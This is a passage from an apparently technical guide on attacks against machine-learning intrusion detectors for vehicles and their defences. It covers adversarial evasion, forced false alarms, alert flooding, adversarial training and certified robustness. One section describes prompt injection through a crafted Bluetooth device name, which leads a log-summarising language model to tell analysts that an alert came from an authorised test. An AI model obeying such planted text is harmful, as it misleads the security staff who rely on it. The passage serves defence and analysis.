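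Physics still limits this attacker:

- **Grip.** A car on a dry road can brake at roughly 9 metres per second squared, so faking a 12-metre error by braking takes at least 1.6 seconds.
- **Continuity.** A false trajectory has to start from the last position the receiver heard. An attacker can avoid this by lying from the first message, as the attackers in the VehiGAN data did. A jump also leaves VehiGAN's input after about a second.
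- **The real car.** Cameras and radar can see where the attacker's car really is, and its radio signal comes from there too. But signal strength is a crude check. At 200 metres, a 12-metre error changes it by only about half a decibel in open space, which ordinary fading would hide.

The last limit is the strongest, but it depends on the receiver having a clear view. When a lorry blocks that view, which is also when drivers need the messages most, the receiver may have only the messages.

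### Two robustness experiments

An attacker can also keep a crudely false message and mask it with small computed changes, as the journal version, *VehiGAN*, describes. Shahriar and colleagues tested such changes with FGSM, the single-step gradient method, and used the same method to force false alarms. They set the thresholds so that less than 1 per cent of genuine samples raised an alarm before the attack.

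An attacker with full knowledge of a single discriminator could make roughly half of the honest samples raise false alarms by changing the inputs by about 1 per cent. Random noise of the same size had no effect. With a 2 per cent change, nearly all of the honest samples raised alarms. Ensembles were much more robust. Most of those that used at least five models, chosen from a pool of more than five, kept the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent even when the attacker computed the changes against all their models together.

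Evasion failed against every individual discriminator, so the researchers left it out of the ensemble tests. They explain that the changes pushed false samples away from honest traffic instead of towards it. A single large step can easily do that by overshooting, and several smaller steps might have succeeded. Smaller steps might also have overcome the ensemble's resistance to forced alarms.

The attack also changed the calculated features rather than the messages. Some of these features depend on each other. For example, a change in speed must equal the difference between two successive speeds. Altering such features separately can produce a sample that no series of messages could create. A tester should instead alter the messages and recalculate the features.

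It is also unclear who would force these alarms. An attacker can sign only their own car's messages, so making those messages look suspicious mainly gets the attacker reported. To discredit an honest car, the attacker would need to infect it with malware or use false satellite signals to mislead it about its position. Doing this to many cars could plausibly get those cars' certificates revoked, but the experiment did not test that.

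The ensemble may also be too slow to keep up with incoming messages. A receiver with 50 cars in range gets about 500 messages a second. Shahriar and colleagues measured up to 0.4 milliseconds per message for each lightweight model on a desktop processor, so ten models run in sequence could need up to two seconds to process one second of messages.

Many other researchers use the simulated messages from *VeReMi* (2018), the first public dataset for comparing misbehaviour detectors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) uses an extended version to study missing data, which is common when buildings block signals or messages collide. Its detector is trained by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward for each correct verdict and a penalty for each mistake, with a larger penalty for a missed attack. The paper compares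 this detector with XGBoost, which combines decision trees.

In the main test, the attacker falsely reports a random speed. The attacker knows the average and spread of each feature in normal traffic, but not the model, and replaces missing data with typical honest values, shifted slightly in the features that vary most.

| How values went missing | Share missing | Reinforcement learning: attack success | Accuracy | XGBoost: attack success | Accuracy |
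|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 1% | 72% | 0.90 | 5% | 0.98 |
| Completely at random | 20% | 58% | 0.93 | 35% | 0.86 |
| Depending on other fields | 1% | 74% | 0.89 | 0.3% | 0.97 |
| Depending on other fields | 20% | 78% | 0.88 | 0.4% | 0.95 |

Anyone who looked only at the reinforcement-learning detector's high accuracy would miss the problem. The success rates should be read with caution, because the paper gives no formula for them. In the first row, the detector's F-score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.83. This requires a recall of at least 0.71, so the detector missed at most about 29 per cent of all malicious samples. The 72 per cent success rate presumably covers only the samples in which the attacker filled a gap.

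A second attack reversed the ranking, so running only one of the two tests would have favored the model that does worse on the other. The attacker replaced values in complete data with unusually low ones. At the strongest setting, the reinforcement-learning detector's F-score fell from 1.00 to 0.93. XGBoost's fell from 0.98 to 0.83 at a much weaker setting, because it began to flag many honest samples.

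The reinforcement-learning detector also caught constant position offsets, with an F-score of 0.98 on complete data. It may have learned the locations of the simulated roads from labelled examples, in which case it could fail on roads it has not seen. Both studies demonstrated their attacks only in simulation, without messages from real traffic.

### What the fleet's servers can see

A security operations centre collects alerts from in-vehicle detectors and logs from the servers behind phone apps, customer accounts and remote services. A model at the centre can spot patterns that no single car could detect. If one account unlocks 3,000 cars in an hour, each car receives a valid command through the normal channel, so its own detector has nothing abnormal to flag.

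Weaknesses in these outside services make up a growing share of reported flaws. Researchers from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024, as described in the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*. Apps, websites and cloud services accounted for 36.2 per cent of them, or about 150, according to *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* reports that this share had nearly tripled since the previous decade.

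These figures are for known weaknesses, not hacked cars. Part of the rise could be because more people now look for flaws in apps. Sözcü also reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

Still, some of the weaknesses are serious. In January 2023, The Hacker News reported flaws in the online interfaces of 16 car brands that could let an attacker unlock, start and track vehicles. New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* says location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles was left accessible online until late 2024, though nobody is known to have misused it.

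### Alert flooding

A centre needs a ranking model because even a good in-vehicle detector produces more alerts than a small team has time to examine. The gateway detector specified earlier may raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, so a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would produce up to 1,000 false alarms daily.

Alert flooding exploits this shortage of time. Suppose analysts can examine 100 alerts a day, and the model ranks a real intrusion 40th. An attacker who controls ten other cars makes each one send 30 alerts that rank higher. The real intrusion drops to 340th and nobody sees it, even though the model's assessment of it hasn't changed.

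Grouping alerts by car would reduce the flood to ten entries and bring the intrusion back to 50th place. But an attacker can then hide a real intrusion among hundreds of trivial alerts from the same car, so each group should show its most unusual alert as well as its most common one. The centre can also reserve some of the analysts' time for each type of alert, so a flood of one type can't crowd out the rest.

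A flood of false alerts can do lasting damage if the ranking model learns from analysts' decisions. After analysts dismiss 300 alerts as false, the next version of the model may rank similar alerts low, including genuine ones. An attacker can poison the model this way without access to the training server.

### When a log contains instructions

Some centres can now use language models to summarise logs or propose a response. A language model receives its instructions and the log as one sequence of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the log, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the centre.

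An eight-byte CAN payload has little room for text that could mislead a language model, but other fields have more. A Bluetooth device name can hold up to 248 bytes, and an attacker can also choose the text in a web request to the app's server. For example, an attacker could pair a phone with a car and use the phone's name to claim that the session was an authorised test and that any related alert should be closed. The car would log the name, and the language model could then tell the analyst that the alert came from an authorised test.

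Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against other products, such as assistants that read email. The same weakness makes the attack plausible against a vehicle operations centre, but its success would depend on the model and how the centre feeds it logs.

The first defence is to treat log text as data. An ordinary program can extract times, identifiers and error codes and pass only these to the language model, replacing the phone's name with "device name, 90 characters". A strange name may itself be evidence, so analysts should be able to open the original. If the centre needs a model to read free text, it can use a separate one that has no access to tools and can return only one of a few fixed labels. An injection could then cause only a wrong label. Putting markers around the log text and telling the model to ignore instructions between them may help, but this shouldn't be the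 only defence because the model still reads the text.

The second defence is to restrict what the model may trigger. A cautious division might look like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Summarise logs or request more of them | Language model |
| Raise an alert's priority, up to a daily limit | Language model |
| Lower a priority or close an alert | An analyst |
| Ignore all similar alerts in future | Two people |
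| Send a command to one car | An analyst |
| Send a command or new setting to many cars | Two people, starting with a small group |

The software that carries out the actions has to enforce these limits, because an injection could override a limit that exists only in the model's instructions. Without the daily limit, an attacker could use an injection to create a flood of raised priorities.

Human approval works only if the analyst has independent evidence. An analyst who reads only the model's summary may be approving text the attacker wrote, so the screen should show the original log lines beside the summary. Each approval should also apply to one exact command and one fixed list of cars, so that neither can change before the command is executed.

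### One decision, many vehicles

A wrong decision made centrally can affect the whole fleet, while a wrong verdict in one car usually affects only that car. According to Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025), compromised firmware can spread to large numbers of vehicles through over-the-air updates. A mistaken response can spread the same way, even without an attacker. For example, a model might flag suspicious frames on one car and propose blocking their identifier at every gateway. If that identifier carries tyre pressure in one variant of the car and brake data in another, the block could disable a safety function in thousands of vehicles.

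A rule that hides alerts is just as dangerous, although it sends nothing to any car. If the centre ignores a certain kind of alert, an attacker can use the matching attack on every vehicle unnoticed. Such rules should therefore expire after a set time unless somebody renews them.

The centre can first send commands and settings to 100 parked cars of each variant, check that the cars still work, and then expand in stages. This takes time during a real attack, so the manufacturer should prepare and test in advance a few responses that it can safely use on the whole fleet at once, such as switching off remote unlocking.

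## Training and choosing a model that resists attack

To catch a harmful frame that the detector in the car scores as normal, the developer has to change the detector's training data, its inputs or the kind of model it uses. Restricting what a server may do does not help against such a frame.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ is for an input $x$ with the correct label $y$. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could send:

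$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $P(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM, BIM and PGD solve approximately, and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice, the developer runs a loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled frames.
2. Use the malicious ones to attack the current model, within the permitted changes.
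3. Add the altered frames to the batch, still labelled malicious.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the whole batch, then start again with the new model.

The attack has to be fresh in every round, because frames that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

The toy detector, which raises an alarm when $2a - b$ is above 0.5, shows how retraining can stop an attack but cause false alarms. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.2 can lower the score of the malicious message (0.6, 0.2) from 1.0 to 0.4. Retraining on the altered message might produce a detector that ignores $b$ and raises an alarm when $2a$ is above 0.7. The malicious message now scores 1.2, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.8, which still raises an alarm. However, the score of the normal message (0.4, 0.5) rises from 0.3 to 0.8, causing a false alarm. An attacker can also force a false alarm more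 easily, because the harmless message (0.3, 0.3) used to need a change of about 0.067 in each feature and now needs a change of just over 0.05 in $a$ alone.

### What the developer has to choose

The hardest choice is the set of permitted changes. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, and a malicious frame reports 80 km/h in an eight-bit signal with steps of 1 km/h. With a budget of 0.2, the training attack can move the value by up to 51 km/h, so it can change the reported speed to the true 100 km/h. The training loop would then add a normal frame to the training data with the label "malicious". The permitted set should therefore contain only frames that a CAN controller can send and that still do harm, as physically defined in the requirement.

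The developer also chooses the strength of the attack and the share of attacked data used in training, and increasing either does not always make the model more robust. *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (Zenden, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work outside the vehicle field in which training on overly large changes reduced robustness, and other work in which adding attacked samples did not always increase it.

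Training against a weak attack can also cause gradient masking, in which the model learns to make its gradient useless to an attacker near the training data without moving its decision boundary. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but frames prepared on another model still get through. The detector will therefore appear robust to a developer who tests it only with the training attack.

Adversarial training can't be applied directly to autoencoders and predictors, because it needs labeled malicious frames and these detectors train only on normal traffic. Training the detector to accept altered normal frames protects against forced false alarms, but it also makes evasion easier. If a detector learns to accept every speed within 25 km/h of the true one, an attacker can falsify the speed by up to 25 km/h without being detected.

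One way to try to make a detector trained on normal traffic more resistant is to use software to insert attacks into the traffic, alter them to evade the detector, and penalise the model whenever an altered attack scores below the threshold. The detector then depends partly on the developer's idea of an attack, which training on normal traffic was meant to avoid. Another way is to give an autoencoder altered normal frames and train it to return the originals. When an attacker sends a false speed, the autoencoder might then reconstruct the true one, and the difference between the two would be a large error that the detector could flag. Both methods need testing on the particular detector before use.

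### Early results on vehicle detectors

Retraining had an early success with the in-vehicle Ethernet detector that Li, Lin and Xiong attacked in 2021, raising its recall under attack from 2 to about 98 per cent. Zenden and colleagues describe the same study as one on CAN signal values, so the type of network is unclear from second-hand accounts. A recovery like this proves little unless the attacker can then target the retrained model.

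At RISE, a Swedish research institute, Zenden and colleagues tested four detectors on the Survival dataset. The dataset, which HCRL recorded in three cars, includes floods, random frames and "malfunction" attacks, which send false payloads under a chosen ID. They mainly used traffic from the Hyundai Sonata. They used one detector, a neural network that judges one frame at a time, to create all the altered frames, changing one input at a time for up to 50 rounds. They then gave the same frames to the other three detectors: a voting ensemble of five simple classifiers, a convolutional network (CNN), and an LSTM predictor. The CNN, which slides small filters along its input to find local patterns, read only the IDs of 29 successive frames.

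The frames harmed every detector except the LSTM predictor, which had been the worst of the four on unaltered floods. The researchers also never attacked the predictor directly, since they computed every frame on a network that ignores the order of messages. Direct attacks evaded the LSTM predictors that Longari and colleagues tested. The RISE result therefore shows that single-frame attacks transfer poorly to a predictor, but not that a predictor would resist a direct attack.

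Zenden and colleagues retrained the three affected detectors on altered frames and found that new altered frames then had almost no effect. The neural network raised slightly more false alarms, and the ensemble became slightly worse on unaltered traffic. But the researchers also used the original neural network to generate the new frames, so they did not test an attack designed against the retrained detectors. They leave that to future work.

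Marchiori and Conti compared two ways of training on attacked data, using all three cars in the Survival dataset. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on attacked data. Their online method trains on each clean batch and then on attacked versions of it, with an attack budget that grows during training. The models classified frames as normal traffic or one of three kinds of attack, and the table gives their average F-scores.

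| Model | Training | Clean traffic | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.257 | 0.246 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.376 | 0.956 | 0.679 |
| | Online | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.671 |
| CNN | Ordinary | 0.996 | 0.462 | 0.374 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.997 | 0.692 |
| | Online | 0.996 | 0.880 | 0.621 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.254 | 0.283 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.367 | 0.963 | 0.661 |
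| | Online | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.673 |

Fine-tuning left the detectors unfit for ordinary use. Two of the fine-tuned models scored not far above 0.25, which is about what guessing would score with four equally common classes. The online method kept nearly all of the original performance, presumably because the model continued to train on clean traffic.

However, black-box attacks lowered the F-score more than white-box attacks did, even though an attacker who knows less should do worse. The difference was slight for the ordinary simple network and CNN but much larger for all the retrained models. This must be partly because the black-box frames came from other cars, whose IDs and payloads the retrained models had not learned. The F-score also drops when a model mistakes one attack for another, although that mistake would still raise an alarm.

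### A closer comparison

Errors in the Padua code are another part of the explanation. Viti corrected and rewrote the code in *Adapt or Get Schooled*, a March 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, advised by Stefano Longari, whose attack studies appear above. The original code used a library that forces every altered feature into the range from 0 to 1, but it did not first scale the ID, the frame length or the time between frames to that range. An altered frame with ID 258 would therefore come out with an ID no higher than 1. The code also converted hexadecimal IDs by deleting their letters, so 1A0 and 1B0 both became 10. Frames damaged in this way could confuse any model, whatever the attacker knew, and a retrained model could learn to recognise the damage. The Padua scores are therefore weak evidence about real attacks, though these errors less easily explain the difference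 between fine-tuning and online training on clean traffic.

Viti compared ordinary training with two forms of adversarial training. In the self-adaptive form, a corrected version of the Padua method, the model attacks itself as in the loop above. In the teacher-guided form, a fixed teacher model, trained the ordinary way, generates the altered frames. This should make training steadier, because a model that has just begun to learn produces poor attacks. But the student, the model being trained, never trains on attacks made for its own weaknesses, so the method no longer solves the min-max problem.

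The thesis tested three architectures: a simple network that judges single frames, and a CNN and an LSTM that judge windows of 40 frames. Each received the ID, the time since the last frame with that ID, and the eight payload bytes. The data came from the three Survival cars and from a Chevrolet Impala and a Subaru Forester in a newer dataset, can-train-and-test. The attacks changed only the payload bytes of malicious frames and rounded every byte at each step. Training used FGSM, FGSM with a random start, BIM and PGD, all with a budget of 0.2. The tests used BIM and PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and DeepFool, which was not used in training.

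The LSTM's average F-score on clean data rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with either method, but the rise comes entirely from the Impala, on which the ordinary LSTM wrongly flagged 10,347 of 137,820 normal windows. Without that car, the ordinary LSTM scores 0.87 and the two retrained ones 0.86. This weakens Viti's conclusion that adversarial training can improve ordinary detection.

Self-adaptive training raised the simple network's false alarms on the Chevrolet Spark from 2 to 1,568 out of 73,197 normal frames, and training with a teacher raised them to 1,650. Both amount to at least one false alarm per 47 normal frames, a rate no driver would accept. The budget of 0.2 had no harm constraint, so some of the frames labelled malicious may have looked normal. On the Kia Soul, however, retraining raised the same network's recall from 0.54 to 0.97 and cut its false alarms by more than half.

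Viti reports two success rates for attacks. The direct rate is the share of correctly detected malicious items that an attack on the model itself could hide. The transfer rate is the share of items that had evaded another model and also evaded this one. A buyer would care about recall under attack, which neither rate gives. It equals each car's recall multiplied by the share of detections that survived the direct attack. The table averages these results over the cars.

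| Model | Training | Recall, clean | Direct success | Recall under direct attack | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Ordinary | 50% | 11% | 45% | 87% |
| | Self-adaptive | 68% | 27% | 57% | 51% |
| | Teacher-guided | 64% | 23% | 55% | 51% |
| CNN | Ordinary | 77% | 11% | 73% | 41% |
| | Self-adaptive | 78% | 5% | 77% | 26% |
| | Teacher-guided | 80% | 5% | 77% | 24% |
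| LSTM | Ordinary | 83% | 8% | 77% | 23% |
| | Self-adaptive | 82% | 5% | 79% | 17% |
| | Teacher-guided | 81% | 4% | 78% | 21% |

After retraining, the simple network caught more attacks than before, because it now detected many frames that the ordinary version had missed from the start. The LSTM gained only one or two percentage points, since few attacks had succeeded against it in the first place. The direct success rate is misleading here, because it makes the retrained simple network look far worse and the retrained LSTM look nearly twice as robust. On the Forester, the ordinary LSTM caught 28 per cent of malicious windows under attack, while the retrained ones caught 25 and 27 per cent.

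Transfer success has a similar flaw, because it counts items that the target would have missed even unaltered. On the Impala, the ordinary simple network detected no malicious frames, so every transferred attack counted as a success. The teacher-guided version did no better in ordinary use, because its teacher had learned nothing it could pass on.

The most suspicious result was on the Spark, where no direct attack fooled the ordinary simple network but 99.99 per cent of the transferred frames did. The network had missed 14 per cent of malicious frames before the attack, which might explain some of the gap. More probably, the gradient gave the direct attack no useful direction, so its success rate of zero was not evidence of robustness.

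The retrained models also resisted mainly the kind of attack used in training. On the Sonata, BIM frames prepared on the ordinary LSTM with a budget of 0.2 never fooled the retrained CNNs and fooled the retrained LSTMs at most 17 per cent of the time. DeepFool frames prepared on the same model fooled the retrained CNNs 80 and 87 per cent of the time and the retrained LSTMs 53 and 77 per cent. DeepFool has no fixed budget, and it changed these frames by about 0.3 on average. The retrained models may have failed because they had not been trained on this algorithm or because the changes were larger, and a real attacker could combine a new algorithm with larger changes. Viti concludes that adversarial training helps mainly against larger changes and that small ones remain a problem, but the Sonata results suggest the opposite.

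Retrained models can also be more useful to an attacker. Frames prepared on the self-adaptive CNN fooled other models 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 30 per cent for frames prepared on the ordinary CNN. An attacker can train a surrogate model in the same way and use it to prepare frames.

All these figures depend on little data. For each car and type of attack, can-train-and-test contains only two malicious payloads for training and two for testing, so learning to recognise one more payload can turn a failure into a success. The thesis gives reason to try adversarial training on each model and car, but its results are too limited to predict how much robustness the training will generally add.

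### Inputs an attacker cannot freely change

A feature helps against evasion if changing it would spoil the attack. A flood needs low IDs and a high sending rate, but its payload can contain anything. A detector that recognises floods by their payload therefore relies on something the attacker can change without weakening the flood.

Zenden and colleagues found that a neural network had learned to depend on the wrong inputs. In their flood test, they allowed changes only to the payload and the last three bits of the ID, so the frames kept their high priority and their rate. Changing about two bits was typically enough to fool the network, most often one in the ID and one in the payload. The network also received the time between frames, which still clearly showed the flood. A developer can often avoid this dependence by giving a flood detector only IDs and timing.

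Leaving out a feature stops attackers from fooling the detector through it, but also stops the detector from using it to find attacks. The CNN at RISE read only IDs, so changes to the payload in the malfunction attack had no effect on it. For the same reason, it would miss a masquerade that sends a false speed under the right ID at the right time.

Payload detectors therefore need features that tie the attacker's signal to signals from other ECUs. For example, a false road speed might have to agree with four wheel speeds and the engine speed, which an attacker who controls one ECU can't change. This benefit disappears if the model's score depends only on the road speed, so the developer should change the other signals and check that the score changes substantially.

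### Model families and their cost

In Viti's results, the choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of training. Transferred frames fooled the ordinary LSTM 23 per cent of the time, less often than either retrained version of the simple network and about as often as the retrained CNNs. The comparison isn't exact, because the simple network classifies single frames, while the LSTM and CNNs classify windows of 40 frames, which count as malicious if they contain at least one malicious frame.

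Still, the advantage has a plausible explanation. An attacker who alters one frame leaves the surrounding traffic unchanged, so a model that reads the sequence has more evidence. But this helps only if the model uses the earlier frames, and the predictors that Longari and colleagues attacked relied too heavily on the last one.

A model with memory also needs more computing time. Judging by the layer sizes in the thesis, the LSTM needs about 2.1 million multiplications for each window and the CNN about 0.1 million. On a bus carrying 2,600 frames a second, the LSTM would need about 135 million multiplications a second if the windows don't overlap. That could take up two-thirds of the capacity of a 200 MHz microcontroller that does one multiplication per clock cycle. Starting a new window at every frame would give faster alarms but multiply the work by 40. These are rough estimates, and the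 studies at RISE, Padua and Milan include no timings of their models on an ECU.

Adversarial training adds computation during development but none in the car, because it changes the model's weights and not its size. In the Milan set-up, preparing four altered versions of each malicious frame takes 22 gradient calculations, and the model then trains on five versions of the frame instead of one.

### Ensembles and shared weaknesses

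An ensemble combines several models, on the theory that an input that fools one will not fool the rest. Suppose attacked frames get past model A 30 per cent of the time and model B just as often, and the detector raises an alarm whenever either model does. If the two models fail independently, only 9 per cent of the frames get past both. But if 28 of every 30 frames that fool A also fool B, then 28 per cent get past both, and the second model improves detection very little while needing more computing power and adding its own false alarms.

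The evidence fits the second case better. Models trained on the same data with the same inputs tend to learn similar boundaries, which is why an attack built against one model can work on another. The voting ensemble at RISE combined five quite different algorithms (logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes). All five read the same single frames, and attack frames prepared on a sixth model still made the ensemble perform worse.

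The ensemble's members should therefore differ in their inputs as well as their methods. If one modelled timing, another each ECU's payloads and a third the relations between ECUs, an attacker would have to satisfy three separate conditions. An attacker with full knowledge of the ensemble can treat it as one large model and search for a frame that lowers all the scores, but the search is harder if changes that lower one score tend to raise another.

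In *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, which covers intrusion detection in general, Haroon and Ali generate attacked data with four methods, identify the algorithms that withstand it best, and combine those in an adversarially trained ensemble. They also separate attacks seen during development from unseen ones, which the Sonata results show is essential. But if the most robust members are chosen one at a time, they may all fail on the same frames. The developer should measure the share of attacked frames that each pair of models misses together, and keep a slightly weaker model if it catches what the others miss.

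An ensemble that raises an alarm whenever any member does has the best recall, but five members that each produce one independent false alarm an hour would together produce five an hour. A majority vote reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to fool only three of the five members.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Every result so far comes from testing specific attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter the model's decision.

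For the toy detector, the proof takes one line. If an attacker changes each feature by at most $r$, the score $2a - b$ changes by at most $2r + r = 3r$. The malicious message (0.6, 0.2) scores 1.0, which is 0.5 above the threshold. The alarm therefore stays on as long as $3r$ is less than 0.5:

$$r < \frac{S(x) - \theta}{|w_1| + |w_2|} = \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.167$$

Here $\theta$ is the alarm threshold, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two weights, 2 and −1. No attack algorithm, including FGSM, PGD and any developed later, can hide this message with smaller changes. If $b$ is a counter the attacker can't alter, only the weight of $a$ matters, and the guarantee increases to 0.25.

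Decision trees also allow an exact check of whether a permitted change to an attack frame could prevent an alarm. The developer takes the range of values each byte could have after such a change and follows both branches wherever that range falls on both sides of a test. If every outcome is an alarm, the frame is certified. A tree that recognises a false speedometer reading only because a byte equals 255 fails under even the smallest change, because an attacker can send 254 instead.

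A neural network is harder to certify because its score is not a linear function of the features. One common method calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron's value and carries them forward through the network. This method never overstates the model's robustness, but it can greatly understate it. Suppose two neurons both calculate $a - b$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero. But if each feature may change by 0.1, the method treats the neurons as if each could vary independently by 0.2 in either direction, so it allows the result to vary by 0.4. In a deep network, such errors build up until the certified distance is close to zero even for a robust model. Including the limits in the training loss can keep them tight, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

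### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any model, including one too complicated to analyse. The detector makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and goes with the majority verdict. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies raises an alarm, and $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

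$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the majority. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$, it gives 1.645, so the radius is about 0.16.

In the toy detector, noise of 0.1 in each feature gives the score a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}$, or about 0.224. The malicious message scores 0.5 above the threshold, so about 98.7 per cent of its noisy copies raise an alarm. The formula then gives a radius of 0.224, which is exactly the straight-line distance from the message to the boundary.

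This radius limits the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each feature, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.167 above. The more features an attacker may alter, the less the radius allows for each. If the attacker changes all eight bytes of a payload equally, a radius of 0.16 covers about 15 steps out of 255 in each byte. If a masquerade attack controls all 40 frames in a window, the same radius covers about two steps in each byte.

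The detector also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If all 100 copies raise an alarm, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.15. With 1,000 copies, the radius rises to 0.25. The car has to run the smoothed detector, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the original model. On a bus that carries 2,600 frames a second, testing 100 copies of each frame takes 260,000 evaluations a second.

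Noise also reduces accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 km/h in an eight-bit speed signal, which would hide the small disagreements between signals that a good payload detector depends on. Less noise preserves them but shrinks the radius.

### What a certified radius leaves out

A certified radius covers only small changes, but an attacker on a CAN bus can make any change that the protocol allows and the receiving ECU accepts. Replacing a true speed of 120 km/h with a replayed speed of zero changes an eight-bit signal by 0.47, far more than either radius above, even though every byte came from a genuine frame. A guarantee also protects only alarms that the detector already raises, and CANdito missed most replayed payloads even before anyone altered them.

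A guarantee for each frame separately does not cover attacks spread over a sequence, such as a speed that drifts by 1 km/h per frame until it is wrong by 40 km/h. To cover the drift, the developer would have to certify the whole window, allowing for changes to every frame the attacker controls. For a recurrent model, the proof also has to include the model's memory, which earlier false frames have already influenced.

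Guarantees for normal traffic can be harmful. Suppose a detector provably raises no alarm for any speed within 0.16 (40 km/h) of a true reading. An attacker can't force false alarms within that range, but can falsify the speed by up to 40 km/h without being detected. The developer should therefore certify that normal frames raise no alarm only under physically harmless changes, and that malicious frames are still detected under the largest changes that leave them harmful.

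Given those limits, certification is most useful for comparing candidate models. If two detectors perform equally well in tests, the one with a much larger certified distance on the same malicious frames is the better choice. The certified distance also reveals detectors that depend on a single byte.

### Costs and coverage compared

For a payload detector on an ECU, it makes sense to choose the inputs and the model family before adversarial training, because training can't make up for information missing from the inputs. The overheads below are estimates where no vehicle study has measured them.

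| Measure | Threat covered | Cost in clean performance | Computing cost on an ECU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on malicious frames | Evasion similar to the training attacks | Varies by car; one model's false alarms rose from 2 to over 1,500 | None added; training takes many times longer |
| Training on harmlessly altered normal frames | Forced false alarms | Small falsifications may pass if the permitted changes are too wide | None added |
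| Removing inputs the attacker can change freely | Evasion, and some backdoors, through those inputs | Misses attacks visible only in those inputs | Slightly lower |
| Judging windows instead of single frames | Frames altered without regard to the surrounding traffic | Alarm may have to wait for the window to fill | About 0.1 million multiplications per 40 frames for the Milan CNN, 2.1 million for the LSTM |
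| Ensemble with different inputs | Attacks prepared on one member | More false alarms if any member can raise one | Sum of all the members |
| Certifying an existing model | Any change within the proven distance | None, unless training also enlarges the distance | None; the developer calculates it beforehand |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change shorter than the radius | Noise hides small disagreements between signals | Roughly 100 times the original model, with 100 copies |

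## Protections around the model

Better training, inputs and certification reduce the number of harmful frames that a model scores as normal, but not to zero. A manufacturer therefore needs protections that still work when the model is wrong. Some block a frame before it reaches the model, and others check the model's output or limit the damage from an error.

### Authentication and separated networks

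A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the frame if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can't send valid frames under another ECU's identifier, and including a counter in the calculation makes replayed frames invalid too.

A CAN frame has little room for an authentication tag. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on attacks and defences, notes that the car-software standard AUTOSAR suggests 24-bit tags. That leaves 40 of the payload's 64 bits for data, so messages with more data need a second frame. A random 24-bit tag has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being correct. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 47 hours on average, and a receiver that raises an alarm after a few wrong tags would expose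 the attempt long before then.

Newer buses with longer payloads solve the space problem but not the key-sharing problem. If all the ECUs in a group have the same key, one compromised member can impersonate any other. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes the same weakness in two newer security protocols. Separate keys for each pair of ECUs would prevent this, but the sender might then have to transmit the same message several times. A central monitor that shares a different key with each sender avoids the repeated transmissions. It checks every tag and destroys invalid frames before they finish transmitting.

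Authentication doesn't stop floods, which block the bus even if every receiver rejects the frames. It also doesn't stop a compromised brake controller from attaching a valid tag to a false brake reading.

A gateway that forwards only listed identifiers keeps many attackers off the chassis bus. If the entertainment side's list doesn't include road speed, a compromised entertainment unit can't send a false speed to the steering controller. The filter needs little computing power, but someone has to maintain a correct list for every variant of the car. The filter doesn't help if the attacker controls a chassis ECU, puts false values in a permitted message or takes over the gateway. Serag and colleagues also describe CANARY, a design in which relays disconnect one section of the bus after another until they isolate the attacker. This can stop a flooding attack, but it may also cut off uncompromised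 ECUs in the attacker's section.

### Fixed rules

The next protection is a set of rules that engineers write from the car's specification. For the gateway detector's road-speed frame, they might look like this:

| Rule | Example | Attack it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Only listed identifiers may appear | Random identifiers | Anything under a listed identifier |
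| Length | Exactly eight bytes | Frames of the wrong length | False values in a frame of the right length |
| Rate | One frame every 10 ms, give or take 2 ms | Floods, extra frames, missing frames | A masquerade with normal timing |
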